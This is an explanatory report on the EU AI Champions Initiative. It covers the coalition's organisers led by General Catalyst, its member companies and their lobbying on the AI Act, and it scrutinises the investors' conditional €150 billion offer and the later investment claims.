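# The EU AI Champions Initiative: its organisers, member companies and investors

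## What the initiative is and who runs it

The EU AI Champions Initiative is a coalition of European companies that campaigns for faster adoption of artificial intelligence in industry and for simpler EU rules on it. Its members range from Airbus and Siemens to start-ups such as Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. General Catalyst, a US venture capital firm, leads the coalition and launched it in Paris on 10 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit, an international meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France.

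More than 60 companies had joined the initiative when it was launched at the Élysée, the French president's official residence. According to the press release, reprinted as Nordic Life Science's *60+ European companies launch the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’*, the organisers discussed the plan with Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), and with the leaders of fifteen EU countries besides France. Those countries include Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but not Italy or Spain. At the time of the release, a select group of chief executives was due to talk with the politicians straight after the unveiling, and technology executives from the companies were due to meet the next day.

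The organisers wanted to speed up AI adoption in established industries and attract more capital and talent to AI. They also offered to work with the Commission and national governments on a "drastically simplified" regulatory framework. More than 20 investment firms, including General Catalyst, said they were ready to spend €150 billion on AI in Europe over five years if Europe got that framework right. Mistral announced a partnership with Helsing, a German defence technology company, on the same day, as Desmarais reported in *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit*. Both companies belong to the initiative, and General Catalyst has invested in both.

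### The law at issue

Most of the argument about simpler rules concerns the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI. Among permitted uses, its duties are heaviest for high-risk systems, which are used in areas such as hiring, credit or medical devices, so a manufacturer that screens job applicants with software has to consider these rules. Mistral and other developers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks and include the models behind chatbots, have separate duties.

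These duties apply in stages. When the EU AI Champions Initiative launched, the duties for general-purpose models were due to apply in August 2025 and those for high-risk systems in August 2026, according to an open letter on the initiative's website. The July 2025 letter asked for a two-year pause. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital laws. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, presented the package as a way to clear "regulatory clutter", according to IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*. In 2026, one part of the package, the Digital Omnibus on AI or "AI omnibus", amended the AI Act and postponed the high-risk duties. A separate proposal, called simply the Digital Omnibus, concerns data protection and other data law.

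### General Catalyst and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg

Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who was General Catalyst's head of Europe at the launch, is the only person who publicly represents the initiative. The press release describes her as "entrusted with coordinating the groundwork" but does not specify who entrusted her. She signed the mission statement on the initiative's site on its behalf, and later signed the July 2025 letter under the name "EU AI Champions".

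That mission statement is nearly identical to General Catalyst's announcement, *Launching the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’ to Unlock Europe’s Full Potential* (2025). Eunews' *EU AI Champions* (2025) quoted passages from the announcement as a "joint note" by the companies. The overlap suggests that General Catalyst wrote the founding text, though the companies may well have approved the wording.

Zu Fürstenberg came to venture capital from a German family business and then academia, according to Bloomberg's *General Catalyst’s Princess President Wants Europe to Embrace AI* (2026). She holds a doctorate in philosophy and entrepreneurship from the Freie Universität Berlin. With Rob Lacher she founded La Famiglia, a Berlin fund that invested in very young companies and introduced them to established industrial firms. Zonebourse's *Jeannette Catherine Prinzessin zu Fürstenberg*, a profile on a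 market-data site, gives the founding year as 2015, though this is less certain than the other details.

La Famiglia and General Catalyst announced their merger in October 2023 (General Catalyst, *Our Growing Family*, 2023), and zu Fürstenberg became a managing director of the combined firm. Sifted, a publication on European start-ups, reported in spring 2025 that nearly all of La Famiglia's original investment team had left or was preparing to leave. One investor close to General Catalyst told Sifted the departures made it clear that the firm had merged with La Famiglia to get zu Fürstenberg. She was still head of Europe in spring 2025, but Bloomberg was calling her president by February 2026. General Catalyst's official biography, *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, now gives her title as "President & Managing Director", in charge of the European business.

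She publicly criticises regulation and backs what she calls applied AI, meaning the use of AI in factories, hospitals, power grids and armies. Her criticism of regulation is less sweeping than the phrase "drastically simplified" suggests. She told Sifted that no single act was necessarily the problem, and blamed a lack of clarity and guidance, along with unintended consequences. She spoke of a structured process with the Commission "on how we can de-regulate" in TechCrunch's *Tech giants and startups join forces to call for simpler EU rules*. Her example was banking, where she said three regulatory bodies often conflict and so slow the adoption of AI.

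No other organiser has a formal title. Companies that want to join fill in a form on the site, and an unnamed "organizing team" reviews it. The closest thing to a staff list is the group that produced the report General Catalyst published with the launch: zu Fürstenberg, Alexandre Momeni, Gosia Majczak, Linda Jäck and Franziska Hempelmann. Momeni and Majczak are investors at the firm.

### A possible forerunner

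A similar group met in Berlin on 24 January 2025, seventeen days before the launch, for the first French-German AI Industry Executives' Dialogue. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German applied-research organisation, and the French embassy convened the meeting with support from the French research institute Inria. The participants included General Catalyst Europe and several companies on the initiative's launch list, among them BNP Paribas, Deutsche Telekom, SAP and Siemens. Fraunhofer's *Call for Action* (2025) presents their conclusions, which address many of the same topics as the initiative: business-friendly implementation of the AI Act, computing infrastructure, affordable energy, venture capital and public procurement of European AI.

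The evidence suggests that the initiative did not begin at this meeting. The participants promised support to "like-minded network initiatives", such as a "European AI championship initiative" that would gather AI providers, investors and industry. This description closely fits General Catalyst's project. If that is what they meant, the project already existed in January as a separate effort, and the Berlin participants were endorsing it. They also had their own plan, a French-German roadmap that Fraunhofer and Inria offered to organise. Neither side has described one project as growing out of the other.

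### The report behind the initiative

General Catalyst's *An Ambitious Agenda for European AI* (2025) is the fullest statement of what the organisers want. It draws on the views of leaders from more than 60 organisations, and several of its charts come from the consultancy McKinsey.

According to the paper, Europe fell behind because the internet and the mobile phone rewarded companies that could reach a vast home market in one language, which American and Chinese firms had and European firms lacked. The winners then built huge computing systems for their own needs and rented them out, so European businesses became customers of foreign cloud providers. The paper argues that AI could go differently, because the price of running a model had fallen more than a hundredfold in two years and capable open models were available to anyone. AI systems can also work across languages and with untidy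 data, including paper records, so a company that missed the last wave of digitisation might be able to skip it. Europe's carmakers, aerospace firms and drug companies also hold data and expertise that a newcomer would struggle to copy. One of the paper's headings calls AI "not a zero-sum game (yet)", though it concedes that Europe cannot compete in every part of the field.

The headline number needs some unpacking. Generative AI, the authors write, could raise productivity by up to 3% a year through 2030. The McKinsey chart behind this has four cases for ten European countries:

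| | 80% of freed working hours go to other work | All freed hours go to other work |
|---|---|---|
| Faster adoption of automation | up to 2.5% a year | up to 3.1% a year |
| Late adoption | up to 0.2% a year | up to 0.3% a year |

The 3% is close to the top of the range, and the estimate depends overwhelmingly on the speed of adoption, which the initiative exists to promote. There is also a currency error in the companion figure for what generative AI would add each year, which is more than €575 billion in the text but $575.1 billion in the chart.

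On this basis, the paper makes two sets of proposals. The first, on markets, calls for a single set of rules in place of 27 national compliance regimes, closer work between start-ups and large companies, and common technical standards for AI infrastructure. It also calls for governments to act as "anchor customers" by committing large procurement budgets to emerging AI companies in fields such as defence, health and energy. The paper argues that a big public contract brings in revenue, reassures private buyers and attracts growth capital. It favours this over more public money for early-stage investment, which it says has already reached levels similar to those in the United States.

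The second set is addressed to the Commission. The authors announce six areas for action and then list five:

- clearer and fewer rules, with the harmonisation of more than 100 technology laws;
- common frameworks for sharing data within an industry, such as anonymised patient records;
- incentives for banks and investors to finance growing AI companies, and simpler work permits;
- more computing power, data centres and grid connections;
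- an EU-wide campaign to build skills and to encourage people to adopt EU-made AI products.

They have several complaints about the AI Act. Companies cannot tell which risk category a product falls into, and large firms struggle to work out whether they count as a provider or a user of an AI system. National authorities differ in how they supervise and penalise companies. The Act also requires high-quality training data, while the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes and has no clear exemption for training AI. These are mostly complaints about unclear or conflicting law, and a company could share them without wanting weaker protections. But they also ask the EU to reduce existing rules, add no new ones, and address "real harms, rather than hypothetical risks".

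One recommendation is that developers of AI models should supply documentation, while risk-based oversight should fall on particular applications. That would suit model developers such as Mistral. It is less obviously good for a bank or a carmaker that builds applications on another company's model, since those applications would face the scrutiny. The initiative includes both start-ups and industrial groups, and their interests may differ on this point.

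### Legal form, money and lobbying registers

Very little is public about the initiative as an organisation. Its site has a copyright line for "EU AICI" but lists no legal entity, staff, budget or board. There is also no public account of who pays for it, whether members contribute money, or how they agree on a common position.

The EU keeps a public list of lobbyists called the Transparency Register. According to a document on the European Ombudsman's site, the Commission representatives covered by the rule may meet only lobbyists who have registered. No entry under the initiative's own name has come to light, but General Catalyst appears to have one. MP of the Week, a site that compiles politicians' declared meetings, marks the firm as registered in *Michael MCNAMARA* (2026). General Catalyst met McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, on 23 April 2026 to discuss the Digital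 Omnibus, the proposal on data protection and other data law. McNamara was also a lead negotiator on the AI omnibus, the separate file that amended the AI Act.

Germany's register has a more detailed entry, the Bundestag's *La Famiglia GmbH* (2026), for zu Fürstenberg's old company, which now advises General Catalyst and shares its Berlin address. The company reported lobbying costs of between €170,001 and €180,000 for 2025 and the equivalent of 1.25 full-time posts. It named five lobbyists, three of whom, zu Fürstenberg, Jäck and Hempelmann, also wrote the report. The only specific project it declared was a paper calling for a European programme in defence technology, including drones and AI. The entry does not mention the initiative, and it covers contacts with the German parliament and government, so the sum cannot be used to estimate the coalition's costs.

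### An investor speaking for industry

TechCrunch found it "perhaps counterintuitive" that a US firm, General Catalyst, should lead a campaign for European AI. The firm's investments are a bigger problem than its nationality, because it owns shares in some of the companies it speaks for and stands to gain when public policy raises their value.

The best-documented holdings are in three members:

- Mistral AI: General Catalyst led a €468 million funding round in June 2024, according to Sifted's survey of the firm's European investments. Zu Fürstenberg sits on the board.
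- Helsing: the firm led a €450 million round in July 2024 and held about 12% of the company by early 2025. Zu Fürstenberg sits on this board too.
- Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image-generating models: the firm backed a $31 million first round in 2024. Sifted gave no percentage for this stake or for the one in Mistral.

Zu Fürstenberg also counts Deel and Personio, two software companies on the launch list, among her early investments. These interests make some of the report's proposals look less neutral. Large defence contracts for young AI companies would help Helsing, and lighter duties on model developers would help Mistral and Black Forest Labs. The firm's investments do not all support European sovereignty. The World Economic Forum's profile of the firm, *General Catalyst*, lists Anthropic, an American competitor of Mistral, among its notable investments.

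In *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (2026), Zuzanna Warso, research director at the non-profit Open Future, argues that international investors have attached conditions to their money, and that the Commission has used their support to strengthen its case for deregulation. She adds that such decisions are harder for the public to follow than lawmaking. Her point has some force, since there is little on record about the initiative's own finances and decision-making. Ziv Reichert, a partner at the London investment firm Phoenix Court, told TechCrunch that founders and start-ups were being left behind in such conversations.

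The organisers reply that they are connecting people who need to talk. Zu Fürstenberg told TechCrunch that much of the conflict between EU rules is unintended, and that the initiative brings regulators together with "the people that are actually in the field". Hemant Taneja, General Catalyst's chief executive, told Sifted that the firm wants Europe to succeed just as it wants the United States to. He said that Europe's AI industry has to be local and that this was a big reason for the investment in Mistral. "We stay away from politics; we focus on policy," he added. The company states in the German register that it does not specifically promote the interests of individual portfolio companies, though it acknowledges a focus on topics relevant to them. The organisers do not say in these replies what happens when a policy would help the firm's holdings at the expense of other members.

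However, the members also speak for themselves. In May 2026, the chief executives of Mistral, SAP, Airbus, ASML, Siemens, Ericsson and Nokia jointly criticised overlapping EU regulation, The Stack reported. The first five companies were on the initiative's launch list, and they would probably have wanted lighter rules without a venture capital firm's prompting.

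## Which companies joined and how the number grew

The press release for the launch names 71 companies, although the organisers spoke of "more than 60". Both Fortune (2025) and pharmaphorum's *Industry steps up as EU debates an action plan for AI* repeated the lower figure. The 71 include three pairs of related companies. Airbus Defence and Space is a division of Airbus, Volkswagen controls Porsche, and the Swiss group Artemis owns the kitchen equipment maker Franke. Counting each pair once still leaves 68, so the organisers understated the membership.

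General Catalyst's launch report ends by thanking 68 organisations for their views, and 57 of these are also on the launch list. The other eleven include the carmaker Stellantis, the drug company Sanofi, the shipping company Maersk and two associations of AI companies. Contributing to the report does not make them members. The overlap suggests that the organisers recruited many founding members while interviewing them. Volkswagen, Infineon, Lufthansa and eleven other companies are on the launch list but are not thanked in the report, and they may have joined after the research ended.

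### The launch list by industry

This table sorts all 71 names in the press release, as Nordic Life Science reprinted it, by each company's main business.

| Industry | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI start-ups | 13 | Autone, Black Forest Labs, Cradle, ElevenLabs, Ethon AI, Langdock, Mistral AI, Owkin, Parloa, Pelico, Photoroom, Robco, Shift Technology |
| Software and telecoms | 11 | Celonis, Dassault Systèmes, Dataiku, Deel, Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Personio, Pigment, SAP, TomTom, United Internet |
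| Cars and other manufacturing | 8 | Franke, Giesecke & Devrient, Loh, Mercedes-Benz, Porsche, Siemens, Volkswagen, ZF |
| Consumer goods and retail | 7 | Heineken, Henkel, Kering, L'Oréal, On, Ravensburger, Schwarz |
| Banks, insurers and payments | 6 | Adyen, Alan, Axa, BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank, N26 |
| Aerospace, defence and space | 5 | Airbus, Airbus Defence and Space, Helsing, Loft Orbital, Saab |
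| Media, games and advertising | 5 | Bonnier, Holtzbrinck, Publicis, Spotify, Supercell |
| Energy | 4 | E.ON, EDF, Siemens Energy, TotalEnergies |
| Transport and travel | 4 | CMA CGM, Flix, GetYourGuide, Lufthansa |
| Health | 3 | Novo Nordisk, Philips, Sword |
| Family holdings | 3 | Artemis, Exor, Wallenberg Investments |
| Chips | 2 | ASML, Infineon |

A few companies would fit in two rows. Helsing is a defence company and an AI start-up, while Cradle and Owkin sell AI tools to drug companies and could count under health. "Sword" is probably Sword Health, which offers physical therapy online. However one sorts them, AI start-ups are a minority. Many of the others are large, long-established companies, and some are younger software and finance firms such as Celonis, Personio and N26.

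The mix of companies does not closely match the industries where AI might add the most value. General Catalyst's report includes a McKinsey estimate of how much generative AI could add to each industry in Western Europe by 2030. Consumer goods and retail, with seven companies on the launch list, could gain the most, at $101.9 billion. Construction and real estate could gain $55.7 billion, slightly more than advanced manufacturing at $53.4 billion, but no builder or property company joined at launch. Hilti, which makes tools for builders, contributed to the report but is not on the launch list.

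### What the large firms and the start-ups bring

The organisers want to bring together established companies and start-ups. In the launch announcement, General Catalyst said that established companies have "scale and resources", while start-ups have new technology and can move quickly. A large firm can offer a start-up data from its own operations and a big first order, both of which are hard to get elsewhere.

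ZF, a German supplier of car parts, has connected 7,000 machines in 60 plants to one digital platform and runs 12 AI applications on it, according to General Catalyst's report. No start-up could collect data from so many machines by itself. Mercedes-Benz is testing chatbots that let factory staff ask questions about production data, for example to find the cause of a fault. Kering, the French luxury group, forecasts demand so that it can send the right products to each shop.

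The start-ups supply models and the software built around them. Mistral makes language models, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and ElevenLabs makes synthetic speech. Cradle's software helps drug companies design proteins. Pelico's software warns factories when parts are about to run short, and the report credits it with a 73% reduction in part shortages at Safran, a French maker of aircraft engines. The report does not give the method or period of measurement, so the figure is best read as a company's account of its own success.

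Safran is not on the launch list, and neither is Stellantis, which uses Mistral's models for a talking user manual in its cars. The start-ups can find large customers without the initiative. Large members also buy from companies outside it. Porsche, for example, develops vehicle software with Applied Intuition, an American company. Membership may help with introductions, but these examples are not evidence that it does, because the report came out on the day the initiative began.

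In BeBeez's *Europe’s AI push* (2025), reposted from the site EU-Startups, Stef van Grieken explained why Cradle, the start-up he runs as chief executive, joined. He argued that mobile phones, social media and cloud computing had created new markets, whereas AI would put pressure on industries that Europe already depends on. He cited carmakers as a warning against responding too late. The argument also suits Cradle's business, since its customers are established drug companies.

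Some members fit neither description. Energy companies, telecoms operators and chip firms supply what AI runs on, and they have their own requests. The report's section on infrastructure, for instance, lists slow permits for connecting data centres to the grid as a problem. ASML makes the machines that chipmakers use to print the most advanced chips. The banks can lend to growing companies, and the family holdings can introduce those companies to the firms the holdings partly own. Exor belongs to Italy's Agnelli family, while the Wallenbergs have large stakes in Swedish companies, including Saab.

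The publishers, Bonnier and Holtzbrinck, are less obvious members. They own large collections of text that developers of language models want for training, and publishers elsewhere have fought those developers over copyright. The launch documents do not address how the initiative would handle such a conflict among its members.

### A largely German and French membership

Of the 71 companies on the launch list, about 30 have their headquarters in Germany and about 18 in France. Together they make up about two-thirds of the list. The Netherlands has seven, including Exor, which moved its legal seat there from Italy, and Cradle, which is split between the Netherlands and Switzerland. Sweden has four, and Denmark and Finland have one each.

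No company on the list has its headquarters in Italy, Spain or Poland. Eleven of the fifteen other countries whose leaders had discussed the plan with the organisers also have no company on the list. The pattern fits zu Fürstenberg's ties to German industry and the launch in Paris.

About ten of the "European companies" are based outside the EU:

- Switzerland: Artemis, Franke, On and Ethon AI.
- Britain: Autone and ElevenLabs, both with offices in London.
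- The United States: Dataiku, Deel, Loft Orbital and Sword, several of which have European founders or large European offices.

The number of members based outside the EU depends on how one counts companies with bases in two places, such as ElevenLabs, which also has a base in New York, and Loft Orbital, which also has one in Toulouse. The AI Act covers foreign firms that sell AI systems in the EU, so members based outside the EU have a direct interest in the rules.

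### How an organisation joins

Filling in the form on the EU AI Champions Initiative's site counts only as an "expression of support". The organisers review the forms, ask the organisations they select to confirm, and may then add them to the public list of supporters. An organisation could belong without appearing on the list. On the site, the organisers invite "leading organizations" to apply but give no criteria for choosing among them, and there is no public account of how they picked the founding companies. General Catalyst had already invested in several of those companies.

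There is no fee, vote or binding duty in the public documents. General Catalyst argues in its report that large firms and start-ups should give each other access to what makes them distinctive and put joint projects into use quickly, but this is advice to European business in general, and the application form includes no such promise. Chief executives signed the July 2025 letter individually, which suggests that the initiative cannot commit its members as a body. News reports that say it "represents" a certain number of companies imply a stronger mandate than the joining procedure gives it.

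LatticeFlow AI, a Swiss company that tests AI systems for performance and reliability, was not on the launch list. It announced its entry separately, in an undated notice that still gives the membership as "over 60", so it probably joined soon after the launch. The initiative's organisers choose the members, but LatticeFlow AI said it had become one of the "official EU AI Champions", which could give the impression that the EU awards the title.

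LatticeFlow AI makes money from regulatory compliance, which some other members of the coalition mainly see as a cost. It sells software to companies that need to show that their AI complies with regulations, and it developed COMPL-AI, a free, open-source tool that turns the AI Act's principles into technical tests for generative models. Petar Tsankov, its chief executive, said the company would use its membership to push for "lean, actionable regulatory rules". The company benefits when rules are clear enough to test against, and might lose customers if lawmakers removed them.

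### From "more than 60" to "110+"

The initiative grew quickly in its first five months. By 3 July 2025, when it published its letter on the AI Act, it was a coalition of 110 companies, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), Verdict (2025) and CGTN's *Top European companies urge European Commission to halt AI Act* (2025). These counts are probably not independent, since all three outlets drew on the Financial Times. Silicon Canals described the coalition as "over 120 European industrial leaders and AI innovators". This higher number might include individuals or associations as well as companies.

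Membership grew by about 55%, from the 71 names on the launch list to 110. Comparing 110 with the figure of "more than 60" would suggest that it had nearly doubled.

Some of the newcomers may have signed the July letter. Its signatories include 17 companies that were not on the launch list, among them the French supermarket chain Carrefour and the Dutch technology investor Prosus. Others come from countries that had no company at the launch: Bitpanda from Austria, Brainly from Poland, Freepik from Spain and Skeleton Technologies from Estonia. Five trade associations also signed. Silicon Canals described the signatories as coming from the initiative, though a signature alone does not prove membership. Even if all 22 of these companies and associations had joined, adding them to the launch list and LatticeFlow AI would give only 94 known members, at least 16 short of 110.

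Growth then seems to have stalled. In July 2026, the EU AI Champions Initiative's site gave the number of supporters as "over 110+ organizations", the same figure as a year earlier, though it described the list as growing. The mission statement on the same page still referred to "more than 60" companies. Perhaps few organisations joined in that year, or nobody updated the page.

Kerkmann and Bomke (2025), in *Europe's technology leaders organise against "Big Tech"*, reported that many of the business announcements at a Franco-German summit in Berlin that November came from companies in the initiative. They gave no new total and did not specify which of the companies in their article were members. Rheinmetall, Allianz and Nextcloud, for example, all had plans to announce at the summit, but this does not show that they had joined the initiative.

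No newer count has been found, and no company is known to have left. LatticeFlow AI's notice does omit Heineken and Henkel, reprinting the launch list with 69 names instead of 71. The two are almost next to each other in alphabetical order, so a copying mistake or an earlier draft of the list seems more likely than two withdrawals.

A smaller group announced in December 2026 could be confused with the EU AI Champions Initiative. Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens pledged to work together on AI projects, under a plan presented by Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten. All but BMW, Ericsson and Nokia were on the initiative's launch list. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* does not connect the plan with the initiative. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reports that the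 projects could generate up to €150 billion a year, the same figure as the initiative's headline number. This is the French presidency's estimate of additional economic output by 2030–2035, not a sum that investors have offered.

### The market value and jobs totals

At the launch, the coalition's supporters had a combined market value of more than €2.9 trillion and 3.7 million employees, BeBeez reported. In July 2026, with at least 39 more organisations than the launch list, the organisers still claimed "over 3.7M jobs" and a market value of "$3+ trillion" on their site.

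The market value looks higher only because it is given in dollars instead of euros. A euro was worth about $1.03 when the initiative launched, so €2.9 trillion was almost $3 trillion. Both totals therefore match the launch figures, and the organisers probably never recalculated them. The newcomers may have been mostly start-ups and associations, which would add little to either total, but if Carrefour joined, its roughly 300,000 employees should have raised the jobs figure to about 4 million.

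The meaning of the jobs figure has also changed. BeBeez described the 3.7 million as the members' workforce, without saying where they worked, while the site places the jobs "across Europe". Volkswagen, Siemens and many other members employ large numbers of people on other continents, so their worldwide workforce is larger than their European one.

The market value covers only listed companies, which leaves out Mistral, ZF, Schwarz and the state-owned EDF. It may also include some wealth twice, because Volkswagen's market value already reflects its majority stake in Porsche, which is listed separately, and the Wallenbergs' listed holding company owns part of Saab. The organisers have not published a calculation showing whether they corrected for this.

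## The investors and the €150 billion

Investment firms, not the member companies, offered the €150 billion. The organisers counted "more than 20" of these firms in the press release, which Nordic Life Science reprinted, but they named only ten:

| Firm | Main business | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Balderton | Venture capital | London |
| Blackstone | Private equity, property and infrastructure | New York |
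| CVC | Private equity | Jersey, with a large office in London |
| DST Global | Stakes in mature technology start-ups | Offices in several cities, including Hong Kong and London |
| EQT | Private equity and infrastructure | Stockholm |
| General Catalyst | Venture capital | Cambridge, Massachusetts |
| Insight | Venture capital and growth investment | New York |
| KKR | Private equity, infrastructure and credit | New York |
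| Lightspeed | Venture capital | Menlo Park, California |
| Warburg Pincus | Private equity | New York |

Six of the ten investors are American, and EQT is the only one clearly based in the EU. General Catalyst leads the initiative. The other nine are not on the launch list, but some members have ties to them. For example, the Wallenberg family, whose investment business is on the list, helped found EQT and still owns a large stake in it.

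Venture capital firms buy minority stakes in young companies, while private equity firms usually buy control of established ones. The largest private equity firms also own power plants and data centres. If 20 firms contributed equally to the €150 billion, each would have to invest €7.5 billion, far more than most European venture capital firms could invest in five years. Most of the money would therefore probably have to come from very large firms such as Blackstone and KKR.

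### The terms of the offer

The investors "stand ready" to invest the money once Europe has "a transparent and targeted, competition-driven AI framework with viable investment opportunities". The requirement for viable opportunities adds little, since no fund wants to invest in a business it considers unviable. The framework concerns regulation, but the press release does not specify which laws should change, by when, or who would judge the result. An investor could therefore decide that Europe had fallen short and invest nothing without breaking a promise.

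The €150 billion includes "new capital and previously raised funds", and the organisers did not publish the split. Fund managers normally have a few years to invest the money they raise, so some of the previously raised money might have gone to European companies even without the initiative.

The investors can spend the €150 billion on AI companies, on businesses that use AI in their operations, and on infrastructure such as energy and data centres. The offer covers Europe, not just the EU, so an investment in a London start-up would count. The category of businesses that use AI is especially broad. Most large companies will probably use AI in some way by 2030, when the five years end, so a private equity firm could count many ordinary takeovers towards the total.

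The researcher Leevi Saari, whom Warso cites, calls such conditions an "inversion of conditionality" because private investors are attaching conditions to their cooperation, whereas governments usually attach conditions to public money. The investors' offer is conditional, but the condition is too vague to commit the EU to any particular reform.

*From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026) connects the money to a more specific demand, a two-year pause of the AI Act, and cites the July 2025 letter as the investors' "pledge letter". However, that letter came five months after the offer and does not mention the €150 billion, and none of the ten named investors signed it under its own name. There is no public evidence that the investors made their money conditional on the pause.

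### How the press reported it

Several news outlets dropped the condition. Tech Monitor described a "€150bn investment commitment", and HLTH's *General Catalyst Launches EU AI Champions Initiative* (2025) reported that the investors "have committed" the money. One heading in the press release describes the €150 billion as "earmarked" by investors, which is stronger than "stand ready".

Other reports confused the investors with the members. Reuters's *EU's AI push to get 50 billion euro boost* (Foo, 2025) attributed the pledges to "the likes of Airbus, ASML, Siemens" and four other companies, all members. AFP's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025) first attributed the pledges to more than 60 European companies, then attributed the €150 billion to international investors.

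Part of the confusion probably came from Ursula von der Leyen's speech at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, in which she said that the initiative "pledges" €150 billion from "providers, investors and industry". She described a conditional offer as a pledge and added industry to those paying.

The Commission kept this wording later in 2025, when one of its spokespeople told *Communications of the ACM* that the initiative had "pledged" the investment ("Can EU's €200B 'InvestAI' Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap"). The initiative's own spokeswoman was more careful, telling the magazine that the investors "stand ready to activate €150 billion" and giving no further details.

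### InvestAI and the other €50 billion

In the same speech, von der Leyen said the EU could "top up" the €150 billion with €50 billion through InvestAI, a new European Commission programme. She called the combined €200 billion the largest public-private partnership in the world for trustworthy AI. The Commission's announcement, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), gives the total but does not give the split or name the EU AI Champions Initiative.

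The announcement details only one part of the plan, a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories". These computing centres for training very large AI models would each have about 100,000 advanced chips. The Commission planned to start with money from existing EU programmes, such as Horizon Europe for research, and use it to reduce the risk for other investors.

The EU itself has authorised much less. A January 2026 regulation provides up to €4.12 billion through EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, according to Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026). Warso and Keseru point out that this ceiling covers all EU funding for EuroHPC, not only the gigafactories.

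For each gigafactory, the EU will pay at most 17% of the cost of building the computing infrastructure, and the participating countries must at least match its share. Private partners pay the rest and all the running costs. If the EU and the countries each paid 17%, private partners would cover 66%. Some of that money could come from the investor group, whose offer includes data centres, and it might then count towards both the €150 billion and the gigafactory plan.

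In June 2026, the €20 billion fund still had no final legal or financial structure. The EU opened its call for gigafactories the next month and by then wanted seven, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

The €200 billion is also a smaller increase over the EU's 2018 target than the tenfold one Warso and Keseru describe. That target was €20 billion a year, and €200 billion spread over five years is €40 billion a year, or twice as much.

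### The deals at the Berlin summit

The initiative next announced large sums on 18 November 2025, when France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025) reported that companies presented 18 new partnerships with a combined €1 billion in investment. AFP attributed the figure to "an EU initiative for promoting the technology", almost certainly the EU AI Champions Initiative, which is a private coalition. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said companies had pledged €12 billion in investment at the summit, but gave no details.

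Kerkmann and Bomke described several of the deals in the German newspaper Handelsblatt. Some extended existing partnerships, and none of the three below had a published price.

In Berlin, Helsing and Mistral AI extended the partnership they had announced in Paris. They had originally planned models that would help military systems "understand their environment" and communicate with their operators (Euronews, 2025). The extension added more specific uses, including target recognition and the analysis of complex sensor data.

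Black Forest Labs announced in Berlin that Mercedes-Benz was using its image-generating models for marketing and design, though Mercedes may have started using them earlier. Both companies were on the launch list. The deal looks more like an ordinary customer relationship than an investment.

Allianz, the German insurer, planned to use Parloa's AI agents to answer routine enquiries and take claims from customers. Of the two companies, only Parloa was on the launch list. The partnership appears to be new, but Allianz already had 90 AI bots from Cognigy, a competitor of Parloa, and had reportedly just extended that contract. Parloa gained a large customer, but it is unclear whether Allianz would spend more on AI overall or move work between suppliers.

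SAP and Mistral also extended their existing work on business software, which General Catalyst had cited as an example when it launched the initiative. In Berlin, the two companies announced plans for what they called Europe's first fully sovereign "AI stack", meaning the layers of technology needed to run AI. The French and German governments promised to choose it over American products, according to *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage* (Blankertz, 2025). That promise may matter more than the partnership, because General Catalyst's launch report had asked governments to become large early customers of European AI companies.

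The €1 billion may include spending that would have happened anyway. Nextcloud, a German software company, said at the summit that it would invest €250 million over five years, or €50 million a year. It was already spending "tens of millions of euros" a year on research and development, so the increase may be much smaller than €250 million. It is not clear whether the organisers counted Nextcloud's plan in their total.

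For comparison, Google had announced a €5.5 billion investment in German data centres a few days earlier. Blankertz noted that the German government celebrated this too, despite the summit's emphasis on European suppliers.

### The €20 billion claim

At the time of the summit, the initiative said that about €20 billion of investment had been "mobilised" for European AI companies and projects since February. Kerkmann and Bomke reported the figure without listing the investments or explaining how the organisers had calculated it.

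Spread evenly over five years, the €150 billion originally offered would come to €30 billion a year, or about €23 billion for the nine months between the launch and the summit. By that measure, the investors were only slightly behind schedule.

The two figures are not comparable, however, because they may cover different money. A particular group of investment firms said they could spend the €150 billion, while the €20 billion could include investment by anyone. "Mobilised" could mean that investors had paid the money, signed contracts for it or only announced a plan. The organisers also did not say whether the €20 billion included the €1 billion from Berlin.

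The €20 billion probably includes much more than venture capital. According to Warso, European AI companies raised about $17.5 billion (roughly €15 billion) in venture funding in all of 2025. The rest could be infrastructure or spending by the members themselves. Handelsblatt reported that the Schwarz Group, a member, was building an €11 billion data centre. If the organisers counted it, that project alone would make up more than half of the total, and it might not involve any of the 20 or so investors.

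The timing also fits poorly with the idea that investors were waiting for simpler rules. The Commission proposed its changes to the AI Act only the day after the summit, and they did not become law until 2026. If the €20 billion came from the investor group, the firms had started spending before Europe met their condition, but if it came from others, it is little help in judging whether the group has kept its word.

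### Would the money have come anyway?

Warso asks whether investors were already going to put much of the €150 billion into European AI companies. Venture funding for these companies rose by about three-quarters in a year, from just over $10 billion in 2024. The increase fits her suspicion, because the market was growing quickly and investors had good commercial reasons to spend more, but it would also fit an effective campaign by the initiative. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what the investors had planned before February 2025.

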